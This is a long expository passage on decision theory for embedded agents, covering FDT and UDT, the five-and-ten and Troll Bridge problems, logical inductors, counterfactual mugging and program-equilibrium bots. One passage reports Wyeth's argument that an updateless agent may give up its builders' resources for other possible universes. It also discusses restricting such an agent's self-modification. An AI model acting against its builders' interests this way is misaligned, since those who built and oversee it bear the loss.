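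The published record is more mixed than either count. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper. Another journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's after Schwarz, as referee, recommended major revisions. He says the main reason was a lack of clarity and accuracy, though he thought the paper made a significant point. Similar ideas also have a history in academic philosophy. Schwarz points to David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act, and the "commitment theory" essay identifies this proposal as FDT's closest academic relative.

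The two academic papers from 2026 still treat CDT and EDT as the main rivals. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem, and argues that CDT is right in every version of it. Sjölander does not assess FDT by name, but his model has a separate variable for the decision theory an agent follows, and he notes that this variable resembles the one in Levinstein and Soares's diagrams.

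## The five-and-ten problem: what would follow if the agent chose otherwise

An FDT agent compares the outputs that its decision function might return. But a deterministic function returns only one of them, and an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove which one. To consider any other option, the agent must then suppose something mathematically false. Such suppositions can make an agent choose badly even when the choice involves no predictor, no copy of the agent and no uncertainty.

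### How an agent can prove its way to the smaller sum

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. They write the agent and its surroundings as two short programs, A and U. U returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. A has the code of both programs, and spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of this form:

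If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten. It can find such a proof even though the ten is worth more. To see how, let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
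2. U then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent knows both programs, so it can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

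Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical error, since everything it proved is true. When the agent takes the five, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true simply because A = 10 is false, and "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000" is true for the same reason. A longer proof search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. A less contrived agent searches for any proof of what both acts yield, trying short proofs first, and takes the act with the higher payoff. This agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the environment is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

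EDT has a probabilistic version of this problem. It evaluates an act by conditioning on it, which means dividing by the act's probability. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero. Assuming that no agent is ever certain, since a cosmic ray might always flip a bit in its circuits, avoids this but creates another problem. An agent that nearly always turns left will associate turning right with damaged circuits, and so expect turning right to go badly. Its reasoning is faulty if it turns left only because of this association.

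Demski and Garrabrant are not worried that intelligent machines will take the five. People make this choice easily, though they can make absurd predictions too. Someone who knows she will take the ten may imagine taking the five and think "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never tries that option. Nobody has yet explained what people do differently.

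### Supposing that a function had a different output

An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem faces the same difficulty whenever it evaluates the option it will not take. Schwarz objected in his referee report that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

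To avoid this, FDT has to block some inferences, and Schwarz argues that the agent's degrees of belief then no longer obey the laws of probability. The agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while also accepting something they refute. He also asks whether, if the function returned something else in this problem, it would still return its actual output in a different problem. If not, FDT might recommend an act in this problem because of the advantages of another act in the other one.

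Some impossible suppositions are still useful. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) compares two statements about problems that no algorithm can solve. It is true that if an algorithm could decide which formulas of logic are valid, an algorithm could also decide which programs eventually halt, but false that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic. Both statements start from the same impossibility, so the example is a good answer to the claim that everything follows from a false supposition. It gives FDT only limited help, because logicians have a precise theory of what a machine could compute if it were given the answers to an unsolvable problem, but there is no comparable theory of what one program would output if another program's output were different.

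The 2026 essay against FDT argues that without such a theory FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem. A realistic predictor runs only something similar to the agent's decision function, and according to the essay there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's output would change if the agent's did. MacAskill raises the same doubt about systems that are even more alike, two calculators that compute the same function or different ones depending on how one reads a minus sign.

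The defenders reply that an agent can infer one output from the other. This works when the two programs differ only in notation. If a twin's program is a translation of the agent's own, for example, the agent can prove that translation never changes what a program does, and so infer from "my program cooperates" that the twin's does too. But the agent is then reasoning from a supposition that may be false, which is how the agent in the five-and-ten problem ended up with five dollars.

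Yudkowsky and Soares turn the objection against CDT, saying that it asks an agent to imagine its physical act changing while the output of its decision function stays the same, which is equally impossible. Schwarz denies this, saying that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that the person's decision function outputs "one box". He adds that the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms involve no impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either.

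CDT also has unresolved problems. Lewis's version, for example, requires judging which possible world is most similar to ours. But experiments can test causal claims, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that a graph of logical dependence would be much harder to construct than a causal graph. Its builder would have to identify algorithms in a world made of molecules and include even programs that correlate with the agent's program without referring to it.

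### Acting against one's own proofs

One repair, called the chicken rule, is for the agent to take an act immediately if it proves that it won't. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of S would let the agent prove that it takes the five, and therefore that it doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, so the argument for S fails. As long as the agent's proof system is consistent, the agent never proves in advance that it will reject an act.

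Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT that gets the same protection without a separate rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for a policy that it can prove leads to that outcome, and it chooses the first one it finds. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, because a false condition implies anything. It would then choose that policy, contradicting the proof.

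The protection applies only when the procedure is evaluating its own choice. If it is applied to a program that always picks the lowest of three prizes, it may report that the middle prize was the best available. The procedure also needs a proof that some policy leads to a good outcome. It may not find one if chance is involved or if other agents are trying to prove things about it.

*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a harder test. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and the agent's proof system (here Peano Arithmetic) is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest utility, and wades if it can prove nothing. It can reason as follows.

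1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. Crossing cannot yield two different amounts, so the two proofs together imply that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and the system can prove this by tracing the agent's code. The system is therefore inconsistent.
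4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. Therefore, if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent can also prove that wading yields 0, so it wades. Wading is defensible in itself, because the agent cannot prove that its own system is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because it is reasoning as though crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

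In a probabilistic version, the agent makes a plainly bad choice. It maximises expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent concludes, by a similar argument, that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It therefore refuses to cross, even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit of utility in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, and however confident it is that its logic is sound.

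One reader of the essay thought the reasoning looked sane in plain English: to cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is safe, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. The author replied with a chess example. A player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is mad. Someone who begins with "I'd have to be mad to play that" might reject a good move only because they never play it.

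Giving up the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Another proposal uses proof length to judge counterfactuals, assuming that the real consequences of a false supposition have shorter proofs than the spurious ones. Eisenstat devised the Troll Bridge problem as a counterexample to this proposal, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an early form of it.

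### Learning by occasional experiment

An agent could also occasionally try each act at random and learn from what happens. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it is worth more. The agent must be unable to tell when it is about to experiment, because otherwise it could treat experiments as a special case with no bearing on its ordinary choices.

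But doing something unpredictably can have different consequences from doing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, so the applicant would learn that stealing is worthwhile. If the applicant stole as a policy, however, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire somebody else.

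Experimenting does not solve the Troll Bridge problem either. The troll objects to anyone who crosses for a bad reason, and randomness is not a good reason. If the troll also punishes random crossings, the argument from Löb's theorem applies again. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can get across if it starts out optimistic, because it then crosses deliberately and keeps getting rewarded for it. Forced experiments are also dangerous, because an agent that tries everything will eventually press any button that destroys the world.

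### Logical inductors

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and other researchers introduced in 2016, let an agent be uncertain about what its own code will do. The algorithm resembles a betting market for mathematical statements. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement on a growing list, and these prices serve as its probabilities. A ticket on a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually works out which statements are provable.

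The bettors are efficient programs that decide what to buy and sell at given prices. Each day the algorithm simulates more of them, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined bets would make almost no profit, however the open questions turn out. Because the bettors' demands must change smoothly with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. As a result, no efficient bettor can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

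This forces the prices to reflect any pattern that an efficient program could exploit, often long before a proof is available. For example, if the digits of π look random to every efficient program, the algorithm will come to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being a 7, until it has time to calculate that digit. An agent can likewise use the prices to estimate the consequences of each possible act before it has worked out which one it will take.

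The prices must eventually respect proofs, though, because otherwise a bettor could keep buying proved statements for less than $1. This causes trouble at the Troll Bridge. According to the essay, an agent that uses a logical inductor and occasionally experiments may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 on each deliberate crossing, but it stops crossing once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem.

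The essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) proposes to solve the problem by giving the agent two separate estimates for each act: the utility it expects conditional on the act, and the utility it expects if it were to choose the act. The essay argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise a bookmaker could sell the agent a set of bets that was sure to lose. But they need not agree inside a hypothetical argument.

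Suppose both estimates for crossing are 10. In the Troll Bridge argument, the agent supposes that it has proved that crossing yields −10. This lowers the conditional estimate, but the agent acts on the other estimate, which can stay at 10. Under that supposition it therefore still crosses for a good reason, and the bridge survives. The argument from Löb's theorem then fails, so the agent never actually has to lower either estimate. The author thought this approach had a high chance of solving the problem, but had not found a rule that would make the two estimates agree whenever they should.

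### A variable for the decision rule

Schwarz suggested that FDT did not need an impossible supposition, because an agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is false of some agents but not impossible. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) develop a similar idea in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Their diagrams contain a variable for the agent's act and another for its decision rule, which assigns an act to each observation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to both the act and the prediction.

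In these diagrams, CDT sets the act and FDT sets the rule. In Newcomb's problem, setting the rule affects the prediction through ordinary causation alone, because the predictor responds to the agent's actual rule. Even CDT recommends taking one box if the agent chooses among rules without first updating on observations. In principle, researchers could test the diagrams' arrows by randomly assigning different rules to similar agents and recording how much money each wins.

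The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy is harder. The same source code produces the rule in both machines, and an FDT agent has to imagine that code producing a different rule wherever it runs. No engineer can make unchanged code do this, so no experiment can show what would follow. MacDermott and his co-authors call this FDT's "epistemic problem", meaning that nobody can say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

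They suggest that conditioning on the rule instead of setting it may be enough for most purposes. Conditioning requires only observations of similar agents, and it seems to differ from FDT only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. But an agent that has already worked out its own rule would again be dividing zero by zero when it conditioned on a different one.

### Choosing a policy without asking what would have happened

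Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to learning for agents that cannot hold an accurate model of the world, for instance because they are part of it. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, without always assigning probabilities to them, and judges each policy by how well it would do under the worst hypothesis in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version and tests it on Newcomb's problem.

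The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent could choose any probability p of taking only the opaque box, and a predictor with accuracy α read this policy and predicted one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). An agent that always takes one box therefore earns 10α on average, and one that always takes both earns 11 − 10α, which are equal when α is 0.55. The program took both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it, the better choice in each case. By the researchers' account, it also found the best policies in a version of Death in Damascus, where the agent may have to randomise.

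The agent never has to suppose that it does something it won't do. It has a list of policies and a formula for what each one earns, and it picks the best. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn the formula. Because nothing was left uncertain, the worst-case rule made no difference, and any method that compared whole policies by their expected payoff would have chosen the same ones.

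The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a separate test with two slot machines and no predictor. In risky worlds, the machine that usually paid better occasionally took 1,000 from the player. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was about 10 in the risky worlds, compared with about 610 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that began by thinking only 1% of worlds were risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution was a disadvantage when only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this. The median shortfalls were then about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 0.4 for the Bayesian one.

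The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no formula for what each policy earns. It has the code of a world that contains it, and must work out how the world's output depends on its own. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who writes a decision problem as a function of the agent's policy has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and they consider making that division most of the work.

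## Counterfactual mugging: whether to choose as if one had not yet observed

An agent that knows how well each policy performs still has to decide whether to stick to the best one. The policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything may require an act that looks foolish afterwards. Under FDT and UDT, the agent should perform that act anyway. In the bomb case the act means burning to death, which makes it hard to consider calmly whether the agent should follow the policy. Counterfactual mugging raises the same question, but the agent loses only ten dollars.

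### A bet the agent has already lost

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe the case as follows. A predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives it $100. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money.

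| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. But the agent already knows that the coin landed heads and that it won't receive the $100, so the act of paying is worth −$10. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with larger sums, $100 and $10,000, which make the policy of paying worth $4,950. It also rules out the obvious ways to avoid the dilemma. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand, and it will not meet the predictor again. If there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so almost no version of the agent has the money. Unlike Parfit's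 hitchhiker, the agent has received nothing by the time it is asked to pay.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested an everyday version. A man is out when a lottery van calls, so his neighbour Bob spends $100 on his behalf to buy one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Two people who replied thought the man should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Another pointed out that the man has a long-term relationship with Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in that relationship. The agent in counterfactual mugging has no such relationship with the predictor.

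### Agreeing in advance, refusing on the day

An agent that follows CDT or EDT would often have agreed to pay if asked early enough. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and compares it to setting an alarm in the evening and switching it off in the morning. An EDT agent will agree to pay at any time before it sees the coin, as long as it regards its own choice as good evidence of what the predictor will conclude. A CDT agent will agree only before the predictor examines it, because after that nothing it does can affect her conclusion, even if the coin is still in the air.

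Both theories can also recommend paying if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. An agent asked for $10 may then be the copy, in a world where the coin landed tails. If it gives that possibility a probability of one half, and wants the original to have the money, paying is again worth $45. This argument doesn't apply if the predictor reasons about the agent's code without running it.

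Not everyone accepts that CDT and EDT are inconsistent here. A commenter on Soto's essay about updatelessness, discussed below, pointed to sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its later decisions and plans around them. The agent knows it will refuse to pay, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Wei Dai, who invented UDT, answered that before the toss such an agent would still rewrite itself into one that pays, if it could. The commenter agreed that sophisticated choice may undermine itself in this way, but asked whether needing commitments is a fault in a theory.

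A symmetric version of the game makes a stronger case against updating. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $10, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays therefore always gains $90. A CDT agent always refuses, because the reward depends on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way, and it always gets nothing. This is a good argument for taking the other outcome into account when the agent gains from doing so whichever way the coin lands. But in the original game, an agent that sees heads only loses by paying, and the symmetric version does not show that it should pay anyway.

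### Wei Dai's two formulas

Dai published the first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, in August 2009. A policy π assigns an act π(o) to each observation o, and π* is the policy that the agent actually has. UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation separately:

π*(o) = argmax_a E[u | π*(o) = a]

Here u is utility, a ranges over the acts available on observing o, and E is the expected value under the agent's prior (its probabilities before it observed anything). EDT's formula is the same except that it also conditions on o. When the mugger asks for $10, the agent compares the average utility of being an agent that pays on heads ($45) with that of being one that refuses ($0).

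Dai soon noticed that an agent following this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. In the example Demski and colleagues use, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent, which knows the payoffs throughout, gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each.

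Because the agent knows which try it is on, each try gives it a different observation, and UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each one separately. Let q be the probability it gives to pressing red on the other try, and suppose its choice on this try gives it no evidence about the other. Pressing red is then worth $5q in expectation and pressing green $10(1 − q), so red is better if q > 2/3. An agent whose prior gives red a probability above 2/3 on each try will therefore press red both times, as it expected, and get $5. If it did not know which try it was on, the two observations would be identical, so a single choice would determine both presses, and it would press green.

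UDT 1.1, from February 2010, fixes this by choosing the whole policy at once:

π* = argmax_π E[u | π* = π]

Of the four policies for the two buttons, green–green earns $10, red–red earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent presses green regardless of what it previously expected itself to do. In the procedure described in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, and selects the best one. When the input arrives, it looks up the output in that mapping.

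The list of mappings grows quickly. Two acts and only twenty possible observations already give 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles every response in one huge computation, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking in new situations. They therefore find UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect, despite its coordination problem.

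### When the agent may use what it has seen

An updateless agent can still use evidence, as Demski and colleagues show with a biased coin. The agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and sees some test flips before the predictor makes the flip that counts. Whether the agent should use the test flips to decide if it will pay depends on how the predictor reasons when the coin lands tails.

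Suppose she considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same test flips. Let h be the probability of heads that the agent estimates from those flips. Paying is then worth −10h + 100(1 − h) dollars on average, so under UDT 1.1 the agent pays if h is below 10/11 and refuses if it is above. With this prior, Laplace's formula gives h = (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. After nine heads in ten flips, h is 10/12 and the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten, h is 11/12, so paying loses 83 cents on average and the agent should refuse.

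Now suppose that on tails she gives the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance, as it stood before the test flips, that the agent would pay. If a particular run of test flips has probability r, a policy of paying after that run raises the chance of the reward on tails by r. Since tails has an overall probability of one half, this is worth 0.5 × 100 × r = 50r, while the payments cost at most 10r. The agent should therefore pay after every possible run, even a hundred heads in a row.

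In both versions, the agent should use the test flips if the predictor does. More generally, one can split a policy's expected utility into branches, one for each observation. If the agent's response to an observation affects neither what happens in the other branches nor how likely each branch is, the best response is the one an ordinary updating agent would choose. Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT agent updates unless it thinks it has a good reason not to.

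### Where the prior comes from

Whether the agent should pay depends on its prior probabilities. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who gives $100 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. Suppose the agent meets this predictor with probability p and the original one with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying has an expected value of $45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $100p, so the agent should pay only if p is less than 9/29, or about 31%. Seeing the mugger doesn't change this, because the second predictor's reward depends on what the agent would do on seeing the mugger.

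An updateless agent has to judge whether muggers of the first kind are more likely than their opposites before either appears. Most people would guess that they are after meeting one, but that guess uses the meeting as evidence. In Nesov's version there may have been no earlier point at which to judge, since the agent learns of the game and the result together. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from in that case. The agent never knew about the coin without also knowing the result, so if probabilities describe an agent's ignorance, it has to construct its prior, and it could do so in more than one way.

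Advocates of UDT also disagree about how early the prior should be. Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes the strongest view as placing it before the agent existed, because somebody may have studied the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then honour commitments chosen while knowing nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Wyeth objects that this would greatly magnify any fault in the prior. Ordinary agents with different priors tend to come to agree as evidence accumulates, but an updateless agent may see the same evidence and still act on what it thought at the start.

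### Beliefs from before the agent had time to think

The problem is harder when the uncertainty is computational. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, asking for $10 if the digit is even and paying the $100 if it is odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent gives each case a probability of one half and would want to be an agent that pays. If it then calculates that the digit is even, it knows that an odd digit was never possible. A fully updateless agent still pays the $10 for the sake of that impossible case.

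Such an agent has to judge its policies by the beliefs it held before doing the calculation, and beliefs formed before any calculation are poor. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues accept that policies chosen using them would be "basically arbitrary". Wyeth similarly worries that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

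The biased coin suggests a remedy. An agent could treat its later calculations like the test flips, and use them except where a predictor's reasoning gives it cause not to. But Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to write this down. An observation is easy to define if it comes from a camera, but much harder if it consists of having thought for longer. They propose treating all of the agent's current beliefs as the observation, but a statement that lists every probability a logical inductor has assigned so far is much longer than any statement to which it has assigned one. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this, but several other problems remain. An earlier attempt, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, produced an agent that was updateless about which system of axioms it lived under, which its author had mistaken for being updateless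 about computations.

After working with Demski on a version of UDT for logical inductors, Soto came to think that the difficulty would persist (*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, 2024). Learning the digit of π may be useful in situations that the agent cannot foresee. But once its choices depend on the digit, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have existed had the digit been different. Soto sees this trade-off between learning and strategy in every piece of information, and sees no general rule for deciding which pieces to act on.

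Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent never has to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the problem is working out what the past self would have wanted. The past self had to decide, while knowing very little, how much later actions should depend on later knowledge. The agent also cannot learn everything first and then choose which facts to use, because that choice would itself depend on all the facts. In bargaining, the same trade-off can lead to commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit before it has thought properly.

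One reader proposed a compromise: the agent updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. This never discourages clear thinking, and the agent still pays the mugger who tosses a coin. The reader was willing to lose to the mugger who uses π because such cases are probably rare. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between learning from the world and learning from calculation, and that other agents would give up the advantage of exploiting those who calculate. The first doubt seems less serious for software, where a programmer can usually tell an input from an internal step. The second depends on what other agents are like, which nobody knows yet.

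### Paying for worlds that are not there

The objection so far has been that the prior may be bad. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, also by Wyeth, argues that an updateless agent could be a bad thing to build even if it had no computational uncertainty. An agent that starts from a prior over all mathematically possible universes may give up resources in this universe to benefit others that its builders already know are not theirs. Wyeth calls this loss a tax and regards an agent that gives up resources this way as misaligned, because its builders care about this universe and bear the loss. If the agent kept updating, its beliefs would gradually merge with theirs and the tax would disappear.

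Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would want to stop updating, but only for future decisions. An agent that expects to meet muggers has good reason to become one that pays, because it can expect to win half of the future tosses. It has no comparable reason to disregard what it has already learned. In Wyeth's version of the game, an agent that loses the toss is offered $10, which it must turn down to qualify for the larger prize. If the agent learns that it has lost before it hears of the bargain, taking the $10 seems to him the best option at that point. But he finds the question subtle, and his intuition favours taking the money in some circumstances and not in others. What should the agent do if the predictor instead demands $10, and keeps coming back for another $10 on the same toss?

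He proposes instead that the agent choose a policy by EDT, using everything it knows at the time, and carry on from there. This agent pays muggers whose coins are still in the air and refuses those whose coins it has already seen. It does not entirely avoid the problem of the prior, because if it can rewrite itself from the moment it is switched on, it may commit itself when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth would therefore either keep it from modifying itself until it knows about as much as its builders do, or give it a prior that makes it wary of early commitments. He advises people attracted to UDT to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know today.

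The tax argument is strongest against the extreme form of UDT, in which the prior predates all knowledge. If the builders put their own knowledge into the prior, the agent will pay only for possibilities they considered open when they built it. Those payments may still turn out to be wasted, just as insurance premiums may.

### What a decision problem tests

In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski defends judging an agent by its whole policy, using a distinction between two kinds of decision problem. The first is a snapshot, which he calls a decision-point, of an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at one moment. This suits an adviser, because the person seeking advice is already in the situation. For a designer, Demski says, a decision problem is a function that takes a complete decision procedure and returns a history of the world. The function may run the procedure on several decision-points,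 including some that occur only in a predictor's imagination. The designer can then work out how well the procedure does on average.

His main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing both full. The agent sees that both are full. If we consider the problem as a snapshot, the agent only has to decide whether to take some extra money, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. Schwarz considers this the rational choice, though he grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. If we consider the problem as a function, it begins when the predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure would output on seeing two full boxes. If the output is "take both", the predictor leaves the large box empty, and the agent never gets to make the choice that CDT and EDT recommend.

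Demski adds that, for the test to be fair, the beliefs given to the procedure should be accurate, a condition he calls calibration. The smoking lesion problem fails this condition because a CDT agent that knows it follows CDT also knows that it will smoke, with or without the lesion, so the statistics about smokers cannot be true of it. The transparent boxes problem has no such conflict, because one can apply the predictor's rule to any procedure and work out the outcome.

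There are two ways to make this condition precise, and they favour different theories. Under observation calibration, the probabilities that come with an observation must match the true frequencies among worlds where that observation occurs. The transparent boxes and the mugging are then both legitimate tests, and the procedure with the best average leaves the small box and pays the mugger. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent's beliefs must also be accurate when the predictor is only imagining it. The predictor may then imagine only an agent that seems to see a full box and knows it might itself be imaginary, not one that is certain of seeing a full box. Such an agent can reach the right choice by ordinary updating. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more cases, but he could imagine being persuaded that the two are equally general. Someone who prefers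 to update can therefore accept most of his argument and choose subjective-state calibration.

David Lewis had rejected conditions of this kind, asking why a theory of choice should not also advise people who are only partly rational and do not know themselves well. Demski replies that this makes sense for an adviser, but that designers do not deliberately put flaws into their designs. He also acknowledges that UDT defines the best procedure for any one observation-calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is best for all of them, because the problem does not supply the prior. The designer must build a prior into the procedure and decide, for instance, which mathematical truths it should include. By contrast, EDT needs only the snapshot, and CDT needs the snapshot and some causal information.

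The opposing view is that no conflict exists, because which policy is best and which act is best are separate questions. UDT correctly identifies the best policy, CDT or EDT correctly identifies the best act, and an agent facing the mugger can consistently believe that it should be the sort of agent that pays and that it should now refuse. MacAskill's global CDT, which judges acts and dispositions separately, is one version, and Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann.

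Demski thinks this misunderstands what an agent is. An agent in nature is a large collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Advice that sets one of its decisions against another is bad for the agent as a whole. But he allows for a large exception. The agent that sees heads and the one that would have seen tails might not share a purpose, because each might care only about what happens in the real world, and the coin decides which world is real. An agent that cares in this way may refuse to pay without its decisions working against each other. Demski has not fully worked out this idea, but if it is right, whether to pay the mugger depends partly on what the agent values.

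## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

In a program game, the players submit programs that read each other's code before moving, whereas in counterfactual mugging only the predictor examines the other side. Submitting a program resembles choosing a policy under UDT, because the player decides in advance how to respond to every possible opponent. But a player who follows CDT has the same reason to choose the program carefully, since submitting different code can cause the opponent's program to move differently.

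### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the two players' payoffs when player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs from which neither player gains by replacing only their own:

U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′

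In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect meet this condition, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. But program games also have cooperative equilibria. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector), each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. So neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once.

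*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to papers by Howard and McAfee from the 1980s, before Tennenholtz's definition. The paper also explains that the idea is of little practical use because CliqueBot compares texts, so it defects against any program that behaves exactly as it does but is written differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to the code, or writing one copy in C++ and the other in Python, is enough to end cooperation. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to judge every opponent in advance.

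### Cooperating on proof

FairBot examines its opponent's behaviour rather than the wording of its code. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues treat it as an idealised program with unlimited time to search. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

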